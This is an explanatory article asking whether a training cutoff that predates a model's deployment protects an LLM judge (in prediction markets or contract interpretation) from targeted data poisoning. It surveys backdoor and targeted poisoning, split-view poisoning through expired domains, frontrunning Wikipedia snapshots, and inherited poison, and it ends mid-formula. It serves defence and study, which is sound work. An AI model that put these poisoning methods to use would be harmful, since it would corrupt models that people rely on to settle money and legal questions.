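# Does a training cutoff that predates the deployment decision protect a model against targeted poisoning?

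## Why might an early training cutoff protect a model?

Data poisoning means placing material in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The danger is greatest when the model's answer settles a question, such as who gets paid under a contract or what a word in an insurance policy means. One proposed safeguard is to use only a model whose training ended before anyone knew it would be used to settle that question. The reasoning is that nobody could have corrupted the training data to serve a purpose that did not exist yet. A political economist, a federal judge and two scholars of contract law have proposed versions of this idea since 2023.

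### How a model learns, and how someone might corrupt it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by predicting which word is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a list of numbers that is often billions long. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning, software runs the model over huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have predicted that text better. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks, by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding it for answers that graders prefer.

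Two dates mark the end of this process, and people often confuse them. The training cutoff is the date after which no new text should have entered the training data. The freeze date is the date after which the weights no longer change, whatever users type. It comes later because post-training takes time. After the freeze date, the model can still read new text while answering, for instance by searching the web. Engineers call this retrieval, and it doesn't change the weights.

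Poisoning therefore has to happen before the freeze date. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on provable defences, describes two possible aims for an attacker: to make the model perform worse, or to cause specific behaviour its owner does not want. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three kinds of poisoning. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants as many errors as possible, on any inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on particular inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model to link a trigger, a pattern in the input, to an outcome the attacker has chosen. The payload is what the model does when it meets the trigger. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect unless the trigger is present.

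The survey deals mostly with image classifiers, where a trigger can be a small patch on a picture. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd phrase and the payload a false statement. Targeted poisoning of a language model, then, is meant to change what the model does in one use, or on one question, that the attacker has in mind. A backdoor can do this if the attacker picked the payload for that use, but many backdoors would be useful to an attacker with no particular use in mind.

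Cinà and colleagues include Tay among their real cases. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements from them. Users could see Tay's purpose while it was still learning. An early cutoff is supposed to reverse this order, so that learning ends before the purpose becomes known.

Attackers can try to poison a model during pretraining or post-training. According to *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, someone who poisons pretraining data needs no access inside the AI company, but also sees little of what the company does with the data, and could probably plant only basic backdoors. This judgment comes from reasoning about the threat, not from an experiment. Post-training offers other openings, such as corrupting the human feedback the model learns from.

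### A contract that names its judge

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out according to real events, such as the result of an election. The mechanism that decides what happened is called the oracle. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the market's usefulness depends entirely on the oracle, and trading volumes are in the billions of dollars a month. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on contested outcomes. These holders may also have bet on the outcome.

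Traders had staked more than $6 million on Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contract would resolve for Maduro if it followed official information, but for the opposition if it followed the consensus of credible reporting.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, opens with this dispute in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, a January 2026 essay published by a16z crypto. Wen and colleagues see language models as assistants to the existing system of votes, but Hall would let a model decide. Whoever creates a contract would name an LLM judge, a language model whose answer determines who gets paid. The contract would specify the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and a cryptographic record on a blockchain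 would prevent anyone from changing these later. Traders could inspect the arrangement and decline to bet if they disliked it. When the contract was due to be resolved, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would settle the bets.

Hall claims that such a judge would be harder to manipulate than a committee, not that manipulation would be impossible. Because the weights are fixed when the contract commits to the model, an attacker must either corrupt the sources that the model reads or have poisoned its training data "far in advance". Poisoning would carry large costs and an uncertain payoff, so Hall thinks it would be much harder than bribing a committee member. Hall also recommends starting with low-stakes contracts and building a track record.

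Hall is an interested party. He works with the research lab of a16z, an investment firm whose crypto arm published the essay, and he advises start-ups and blockchain protocols. These ties don't make his reasoning wrong, but he doesn't estimate what poisoning would cost, so readers have to take his word for how difficult it would be.

In a hypothetical case similar to the Venezuelan one, a market opens a contract on a presidential election in a country where both sides are likely to claim victory. The contract names an exact version of an LLM as the judge, and the developer fixed that version's weights two months before anyone wrote the contract. After the vote, both candidates declare victory, and several million dollars depend on the model's answer. A trader who is about to lose would like to have poisoned the model. Could the trader have done it?

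### A judge's two reasons

A version of the same question had already come up in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, which a US federal appeals court decided in May 2024. The parties disagreed about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on another point, but in a concurring opinion, Newsom (2024) describes asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard the landscaping question. The opinion also considers whether courts should use such models as one aid among several for determining the ordinary meaning of words.

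Judge Newsom calls it a real concern that future litigants might corrupt training data to get the interpretation they want, but he offers two answers. First, most models have a training cutoff, so it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to pollute the inputs retroactively". Second, and more fundamentally in his view, GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, and it seemed to Newsom "almost inconceivable" that anyone could secretly add enough text to make a difference. He suggests asking several models instead of one in case an AI company that is party to a lawsuit doctors its own product.

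Timing and volume are separate defences. If the volume of training data protected a model, it would do so even against an attacker who knew the model's use years ahead, whereas an early cutoff could protect a model that a handful of documents would be enough to poison. The volume argument depends on a guess about how much poison an attacker needs, which experimenters have since measured. Even if that guess is badly wrong, the timing argument is unaffected.

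Newsom admits in the opinion that he is somewhat unsure what data the models train on, and notes that it is next to impossible to tell which of those data a model used for a given answer. A party who lost because of a poisoned answer would therefore have a hard time proving it.

*Generative Interpretation* (2023), a work by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that Newsom cited, had reached a similar conclusion in a footnote. It calls the danger that parties to a contract might plant helpful meanings in models' training data "far-fetched", because the models' sources are vast and because people who sign a contract expect the other side to perform, so they do not prepare for a lawsuit. The second reason is a good one for a sewage agreement or a prenup, but much weaker for a prediction market, where every contract is a bet and every trader knows from the start that somebody will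 lose.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Assembled from their reasons, it needs five premises:

1. An attacker who wants to aim poison at a use has to know of that use.
2. Nobody could foresee this use before the training cutoff.
3. Nothing enters the weights after the cutoff.
4. Poison that someone planted without this use in mind is of little value for it.
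5. The model's answer depends on its weights alone.

The first two premises together rule out a targeted attack before the cutoff, and premise 3 rules one out afterwards. Premise 4 deals with poison that other people planted for other reasons, or on the off chance that it would be useful. Premise 5 rules out attacks that bypass training. If all five hold, the losing trader in the election example could not have rigged the judge. Each premise is necessary. Without premise 4, for example, the trader might find a use for an existing backdoor.

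The US standards agency's official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts them by the stage in a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The argument from dates is that the attack must happen during training, when the attacker does not yet know what the model is for, so the stage of the attack limits the attacker's knowledge.

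Some evidence suggests that this kind of ignorance hinders an attacker. Cinà and colleagues examined whether each attack requires the attacker to know beforehand which inputs the model should get wrong. They found that this knowledge is crucial for some attacks, although earlier papers had not said so explicitly. An attack built around specific inputs should not be expected to work on others, even others of the same class. This is evidence for premise 1 and, less directly, for premise 4, but it comes mainly from image classifiers, and many other attacks may not require this knowledge.

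The argument also has a strong version, in which a model with an early cutoff cannot have been poisoned to target its later use. Hall defends only a weaker version, in which poisoning becomes an expensive gamble. The weaker version needs the premises to be only roughly true. It would still hold, for instance, if attackers could guess at future uses but usually guessed wrong. That might be enough protection for a market handling small bets, but a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars could make even a poor gamble attractive.

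A model whose training ended before the election cannot know from its training who won, so somebody has to supply it with news. Hall's design does this by listing sources in the contract. For the election judge, Premise 5 can therefore only mean that an attacker could hope to tamper only with the weights, and that the prompt and the news reports are sound. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) notes that a model with a past training cutoff and no web access will give different results from one that can go online, where it may find details about the parties and their dispute. Arbel and Hoffman want anyone who offers a model's output to a court as evidence to disclose which kind of model produced it.

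### The order of events

The argument that an early cutoff protects a model depends on the order of several events. The table lists them in the required order, with made-up dates for the election contract.

| Event | What happens | Election example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text published | Somebody puts a page on the web | Any time up to June 2025 |
| Text collected | The developer, or an archive it draws on, copies the page | Up to June 2025 |
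| Training cutoff | The developer stops adding new text | 30 June 2025 |
| Freeze date | The developer stops changing the weights | 15 November 2025 |
| Use decision | Somebody decides, or announces, that this model will do this task | 15 January 2026, when the contract names the model |
| Question asked | The model receives the dispute and answers | October 2026, after the vote |

A page that the trader publishes in February 2026 would miss the cutoff by more than seven months. A page from May 2025 would have been in time, but there was no contract then. The four and a half months between the cutoff and the freeze date are less clear, because the weights are still changing even though no new web text should be arriving. Newsom's reasoning relies on the cutoff, while Hall's relies on the freeze date. It is safer to require that the use decision come after the freeze date.

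Real cases do not always follow this order. The policy in *Snell* dates from 2017, and GPT-4, which Newsom gives as an example of a model with a cutoff, was trained on data up to September 2021. In principle, an insurer or a policyholder had about four years to publish slanted material on the meaning of "landscaping" and get it into the training data. But nobody could have known in those years that a judge would ask a chatbot, which Newsom did "on a lark". In Hall's scheme, the contract and the use of the model arise together after the weights are fixed, so an attacker has less information to work with.

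A carelessly worded contract clause can allow the use of a model trained after the parties decided to use it. Arbel and Hoffman expect businesses to start writing "Choice of Model" clauses, which specify the model that will help a court interpret a contract. Their sample clause names "[Model X, version Y or any successor]". They argue that a clause naming a model without a version should also cover later versions, as contracts do when they refer to regularly updated technical standards. Parties who want the model frozen at signing would have to say so. If the clause allows successors, anyone who has read it can publish text and wait for the next model to be trained. Hall avoids this by insisting on one exact version.

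### Where the argument is plainly right

Text that did not exist when training closed cannot have shaped the weights. Researchers also rely on this fact outside security. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how language models score transcripts of companies' earnings calls, where one worry is that a model may have learned during training how the stock market reacted to a call. For each model, the paper treats calls from before the cutoff as potentially contaminated and later ones as clean, because the model "cannot have" seen them. A call from before the cutoff may or may not have had an effect, and in this study the evidence suggested that cutoffs were not the reason models disagreed.

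An early training cutoff rules out poisoning by anyone who acts only after a contract opens. That excludes many potential attackers, because the motive to cheat is strongest once people can see how much money is riding on an open contract. Existing markets have suffered such attacks. In one case, someone allegedly edited an online map that a contract about territory in Ukraine depended on. An attacker who first notices the opportunity when the election contract opens can't change the weights of a model that already exists, however rich the attacker is. That leaves the much smaller group of people who acted before the cutoff, either on a guess about the future or for other reasons.

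Fixed weights also let everyone examine the same model. Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that traders who know which model will rule on their bets can account for its tendencies in the price. Arbel and Hoffman likewise expect parties to run a draft contract through the chosen model before they sign it. Nobody can test a committee this way, because its members may change their minds or be replaced between the bet and the ruling. This advantage comes from freezing the model, whatever its cutoff date.

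An early cutoff also keeps a model from learning the outcome of the dispute it will judge, which is useful even when there is no attacker. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes using a language model to grade the clarity of prediction-market rules, and raises the concern that the model might already know how a famous dispute turned out, which could bias the grade. *Generative Interpretation* raises the same problem for appeals, where the training data may contain the trial court's decision in the case under appeal. A model judging an election dispute has not been trained on the ruling, or on the months of partisan commentary that follow a disputed count, if its training ended before the vote.

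## When is a model's training really closed?

The model in the election example had a known training cutoff and a known freeze date, but real developers seldom publish both. Most of those who publish anything give a single "knowledge cutoff" to tell users when the model's facts start to go stale, not as a promise about security. If that date is the cutoff in premise 3 (nothing enters the weights after the cutoff), the premise is false for several current models, because training changed their weights after that date, sometimes months later. A weaker premise, that nothing enters the weights after the freeze date, is true by definition, but it is hard to find out when that date was.

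### The published date

Anthropic gives two dates for some of its Claude models. Its *Choosing a model* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" as the broader range of the data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January 2025 and July 2025. A contract that relied on the January date would not cover the next six months, when people were still publishing text that the model learned from.

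OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a stated knowledge cutoff of 30 April. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, the company's crawler gathered web pages until about May, and some training data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release. OpenAI does not specify what the latest data was. It may have been work by hired professionals, which a stranger would find hard to tamper with, or conversations with users, which would be easier.

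Many developers give no training cutoff date. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of models on Japanese financial exams, lists twelve recent models but has a reported cutoff for only three.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure cutoffs from outside. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, 200 for each month. Models had to answer without searching the web. A model's accuracy is higher for the months that its training covered well and falls for later months. The measured cutoff is the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, low level.

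| Model | Released | Stated knowledge cutoff | Latest training data disclosed | Measured boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | None | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | None | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
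| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | None | None | March 2026 |

Both OpenAI models appear to contain information from after their stated cutoffs. The June result for Astra is firm, since 97% of samples gave that month again when Li and colleagues redrew their sample of questions 1,000 times. For Sol, most samples gave dates between March and June, so its information could extend as little as one month past its stated cutoff.

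Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but its measured boundary is February, so the test missed five months of later data. Such a test can show that training reached at least a certain month, but not that it stopped there. If somebody had planted a few pages in June about one word in insurance policies, the accuracy figures would not reveal it.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events and compared the results with the cutoffs that developers and models reported. xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI declares. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its accuracy held up until September 2023 and OpenAI declares a cutoff in mid-2024. Some models' accuracy dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on events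 after February 2023 and much worse on those after December 2024, which Pęzik and colleagues tentatively attribute to different stages of training.

A model may also have learned a fact but not give it when asked a plain question. GPT-6 Astra answered 54% of the questions about January to September 2026 correctly when it had to choose an option, but it chose "I don't know" 96% of the time when Li and colleagues allowed that answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tested models with questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, found that most models that knew about the reform still answered according to the old map by default.

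Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a similar case. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers wrote in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this doesn't prove a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

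Stated cutoffs can err in the other direction too. Cheng and colleagues introduced the "effective cutoff" in 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) explains that the method takes versions of the same documents from different months and finds the month whose text the model rates as most probable. That month is often earlier than the stated cutoff, partly because web archives contain many old copies of pages that developers fail to remove as duplicates. An early effective cutoff is no reassurance about poisoning, because it indicates that old copies outweighed new ones in training, and the new ones may still be there.

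Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the latest possible date for its training data, or allowing a few months after the stated cutoff. For a contract worth millions, the release date is the better choice. A contract naming an exact version that is already public meets this condition, as long as that version does not change afterwards.

### Old lists of links, new pages

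The date of a dataset may not be the date of its contents. Some very large image datasets contain no images, because storing them would be expensive or would raise problems of copyright and privacy. They are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and whoever wants to train on them has to visit the addresses and download whatever is there that day. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They call the attack split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different things. It works as follows:

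1. A maintainer compiles the list in 2021. At one address there is a photograph of a dog, with a matching caption.
2. The owner of that website stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the same address.
4. A developer downloads the dataset in 2025 and gets the attacker's image with the 2021 caption.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data, because the image stays in place as long as the attacker pays for the domain.

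Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that, for $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images, would have cost $60. Older lists were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in a dataset from 2010, but only 0.3% of those in a large English dataset from 2022. New lists can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

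The attack works only if people still download these lists. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing ads on it.

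The proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The maintainer publishes each image's address and hash. The downloader computes the hash again and discards any image that doesn't match.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added image hashes. Two other datasets already had hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download them didn't check the hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, and this protects people who turn it on. A later version of the paper lists three datasets released in 2023 without hashes, even though the attack was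 already public. Some datasets are still distributed as lists of links, including Re-LAION-5B, a later LAION release with 5.5 billion links.

Developers have a reason to skip the hash check, because a strict one would discard many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other images still online had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it. Even a strict check can't catch an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer compiled the list, because its hash will match.

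This attack is less worrying for a model that judges written disputes, because large text datasets usually contain the text itself. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and one of OpenAI's listed sources for GPT-6 Astra, stores copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain later can't alter them. Publishers of text datasets can also hash whole files, as RedPajama's makers did after a user asked for it in the Hugging Face discussion *Data Integrity Checksums*. But a developer who says "we used only data from 2021" may mean a 2021 list of web addresses whose pages were downloaded last month, so the date to ask for is the download date.

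### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots of the site, which are complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes at intervals. If an attacker adds a false sentence just before the software copies the page, the sentence stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

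In 2022, copying for the English Wikipedia snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. Predictions based on this pattern were mostly right to within half an hour. Allowing for another half hour of uncertainty about the earlier copying times, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copy. Roughly a third of the reversals in the Wikipedia data took longer than that.

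The attacker still has to time the edit so that it lands before the snapshot but too late for editors to remove it first. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing who tried once on every article could get a false edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They calculated this from records of past edits and made none themselves. They concede that Wikipedia would block anyone who edited on that scale, but an attacker who cared about a single article could try again at every snapshot. Most of the other languages they examined were easier targets than English, with a median of 8.2%.

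Frontrunning takes place before the cutoff and exploits a disadvantage of having one. If the closing date is predictable, an attacker can add poisoned content just before it, so that any correction comes too late to be included in the data.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole day. Since editors took about two and a half hours on average to catch vandalism, spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles from a single edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could copy the articles, wait a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before publishing. In the edit records, editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither defence works against a falsehood plausible enough that editors read it and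 leave it, and both are weaker for articles that few people watch.

The 6.5% estimate describes a process that Wikimedia is now retiring. Wikimedia labels the old article dumps as deprecated and offers a new set of exports. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes its engineers' plan to generate the files from a stored table of page histories and switch off the old system. This should make the old timetable useless to an attacker. It should also make a waiting period easier to add, because software could look up which edits other people later undid, but the change does not add one by itself.

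### What changes after pretraining

Post-training takes place in the months between the cutoff and the freeze date, and Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's as "substantial". The company's training mix includes text from other models, and may include feedback, bug reports and other data that users have agreed to share. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, and on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

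An attacker can therefore try to contribute just by using the product, without publishing anything on the web. How much influence one user could have after the company's filtering is unclear. Text from older models is a separate concern because, as Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, a model that learns from another model's answers can inherit its poison. A paragraph that a model wrote in July 2026 may carry something that an attacker planted in 2024, so the paragraph's date doesn't show when the poison was planted.

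The best available remedy for post-training is a disclosure like the one OpenAI made for Astra, with the latest date on which any data came in, though outsiders can't verify it.

Training can also resume after release. Suppose the prediction market fine-tunes its judge in February 2026, training it further on past disputes so that it follows the market's rules more closely. The contract named the model in January, so the weights are changing after the decision to use it, and the argument from dates no longer applies to the fine-tuned model. Extra training can also activate some backdoors that were harmless before. A market that wants a specialised judge should fine-tune it before opening the contract.

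If a provider runs the model on its own servers, it can change the weights without the user doing anything. Li and colleagues recorded the dates of their tests on OpenAI's models because a company may update a model under the same name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and a new version gets a new ID. But for some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases, which point to the newest snapshot. In 2025, its *Models overview* stated that an alias typically moved within a week of a new release. A contract that named an alias would have the same defect as one that named a model "or any successor", because both could cover a version trained after the contract was signed.

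Anthropic warns that even when a model's weights are fixed, changes to the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word from the model's predictions, can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Companies also write hidden instructions for their chatbots. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's instructions for its Claude chatbot mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. None of this poisons the weights, and most users would never notice. But a minor difference could change the model's answer in a close call such as a disputed election.

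### Fixing the weights in public

Hashing works for weights as well as for images. The developer of the election judge could compute a hash of the weights on 15 November 2025 and publish it in a dated public record, and the contract could include it in January. When the dispute arose in October 2026, anyone with the file could check that it was the same one. The hash would prove that these exact weights existed by 15 November, which is the fact the argument from dates most depends on, but it would prove nothing about the training data. If somebody had planted poison in May, the developer would have hashed the poisoned weights. Esfandiari and colleagues similarly consider signed and authenticated models "likely not enough" against poisoning.

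A published hash also doesn't help much if the weights are secret, because outsiders can't compute the hash of a file they don't have, and a company could publish one hash while running another model. Hall's proposal to record the model version on a blockchain has this weakness when the model runs on a company's server. The record would stop traders from changing the model name in the contract, but the company could still run a different model under that name. The company may well be honest, and it would have a reputation to lose, but traders would still have to trust it, and avoiding that was one attraction of an AI judge.

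Open weights, which anyone can download, remove most of this problem. Each trader can keep a copy, check its hash and run the agreed prompt using the same software. Pęzik and colleagues observe that the release date is a hard limit on how recent an open-weight model's training data can be, but a less reliable one for a model available only through a company's servers. However, an attacker can also experiment on a private copy of an open-weight model.

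Finding out what a model was trained on requires records made before training. *Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, introduces a tool for this that makes compact fingerprints of datasets, so people can compare datasets without seeing the raw data. The company says that after a poisoning attack most organisations can't establish which data they used. A developer who published a fingerprint before training could later show an auditor that a given archive was the one it had committed to. The auditor would still need separate evidence that the developer trained on that archive and nothing else.

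Open weights don't guarantee this kind of record. Li and colleagues found no overall cutoff date for any of the open-weight models in their main comparison, which came from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all state one for models whose weights they keep secret. Whoever chooses a market's judge today may therefore have to decide between a model whose weights can be verified and one whose training is better documented. Verifiable weights matter more for the argument from dates, because they let traders confirm for themselves that the model existed before the contract.

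## How much does an attacker lose by not knowing the use in advance?

Suppose every date check confirms that the election judge's weights existed before anyone wrote the contract. Any attacker then had to poison the model without knowing about the contract. Premise 1 (an attacker who wants to aim poison at a use has to know of that use) implies that this is a serious handicap, and learning theorists have worked out how serious it can be in a simplified setting. Premise 2 (nobody could foresee the use) depends less on mathematics than on how predictable elections and markets are.

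### Who moves first

Theorists describe poisoning as a game. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, give the order of play for an attacker who knows the question:

1. The attacker chooses a source of data, meaning how often each kind of example turns up and with which label.
2. The source produces a training set and, separately, one test question with its correct answer.
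3. The attacker looks at both and alters up to a fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of the training examples.
4. The learning algorithm trains on the altered set.
5. The attacker wins if the trained model gets that one question wrong.

With an early training cutoff, the attacker alters the data and training ends before the question appears. Theorists studied this version first, in the 1980s. Comparing it with the version in which the attacker sees the question before altering the data shows what the attacker gains from that knowledge.

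Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary supply each training example with probability η. They proved that, for almost any learning problem, an algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, the share of bad examples has to stay below about 9%, however much data there is. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied an attacker who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. With enough data, an algorithm can then guarantee an error as close to 2η as desired, but no algorithm can guarantee less than 2η. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that allowing the model to answer partly at random reduces 2η to 1.5η. In all these results, a more complicated learning problem requires more data but doesn't raise the error.

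*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who chooses which training examples to replace and also knows the test question. The lowest error an algorithm can guarantee against this attacker is proportional to η × d, where η is the fraction of examples the attacker can replace and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are.

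A learning algorithm picks a rule from a set of candidates. The VC dimension of the set, written d, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label with every possible combination of yes and no. For example, the set might contain every rule that labels dots on one side of a straight line yes and dots on the other side no. These rules can label three dots on a sheet of paper in all eight possible ways, provided the dots are not in a row, but they cannot label any four dots in all sixteen ways, so d is 3. More flexible sets of rules have a larger d.

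| What the attacker can do | Knows the question? | Lowest error an algorithm can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply a random share η of the examples | No | About η/(1 − η) |
| Choose a share η of the examples and replace them | No | About 2η |
| Choose a share η of the examples and replace them | Yes | Somewhere between ηd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller) and 42ηd |

The last two rows differ only in what the attacker knows, so comparing them is the most direct test of premise 1. Suppose the attacker can replace one example in 10,000 and d is 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know the question can cause an error of about 0.02% against the best algorithm. An attacker who knows it can force an error of at least 0.3% on an unfavourable source of data, more than fifteen times as much. The true figure could be far higher, because the upper bound, 42ηd, exceeds 100% here and so guarantees nothing.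 Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge the large gap between their two constants. With these constants, d must be above 64 for the theory to prove that knowing the question helps.

Their proof also shows that the advantage comes from knowing where to put the poison. Suppose a training set of a million documents includes about 500 on each of 200 obscure topics, and an attacker can replace 1,000 documents. An attacker who knows which topic the question will be about can remove every true document on it with about 500 replacements. An attacker who doesn't know can use the same 1,000 replacements to wipe out only two topics, and the chance that a question about an obscure topic falls on one of those two is 1%.

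A blind attacker may also be unable to cover several targets at once, since *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that it may be impossible to affect several different test questions with a single set of poison, even if each would be vulnerable alone. Attacks on image classifiers are especially specific. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) describe attackers who compute tiny changes to training images so that the model will misjudge one particular picture. These attackers knew the target exactly, but when the researchers tested 500 such images on a model trained from scratch, only 8% contributed to the attack's success.

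### Why the bounds don't transfer to language models

These theorems are about yes-or-no questions and an attacker who can see, change or delete any training example. A real attacker who publishes web pages is weaker, because they can't delete anyone else's pages and never see the full training set.

Real models may also be weaker, because the guarantees apply to the best possible algorithm, not the one developers use. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, attacked four kinds of model on real datasets and found that the more accurate kinds, such as neural networks for images, could be easier to poison. They suggest that a model that fits its training data very closely is easier to confuse about a single case. Two standard remedies for overfitting didn't help. A language model with billions of weights is so flexible that 42ηd would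 be far above 100% for any realistic η, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

Gao and colleagues also found that learning remains possible, even against an attacker who knows the question, if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, so that their share shrinks towards zero. If the share stays constant, the attacker can push the error towards 100% on some problems. Which case applies to a language model depends on how much poison an attacker needs as models grow, and only experiments can determine that.

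The theory is more useful for showing which questions are at risk. These include close calls as well as obscure topics. Chornomaz and colleagues study a training set of biased coin tosses, with an attacker who knows how the next toss will land. Altering 1% of the tosses won't change anyone's prediction if the coin comes up heads 90% of the time, but it might if the coin comes up heads 50.5% of the time. The difficult cases lie within roughly √η of an even split, where η is the fraction of tosses the attacker can alter, so for η = 1% they run from about 40% to 60% heads.

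Text on the web contradicts itself, so no rule can agree with all of it. In that setting the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is larger than dη whenever dη is below 1. If dη is 1%, for example, the extra error is around 10%. An algorithm that uses no randomness does even worse. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can push its error to at least twice that of the best rule, and when the text is evenly split, the best rule is already wrong half the time.

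A prediction market needs a judge when sources disagree about who won, as they did over Venezuela. Those are also the questions on which a small bias introduced in training could change the judge's answer.

### What a blind attack is worth

Attackers who don't know the use can still gamble on it. Whether the gamble pays depends on four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well:

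expected gain = (chance that the model learns the text) × (chance that somebody chooses this model) × (chance that the use arises) × (chance that the poison works) × (value of success) − (cost)

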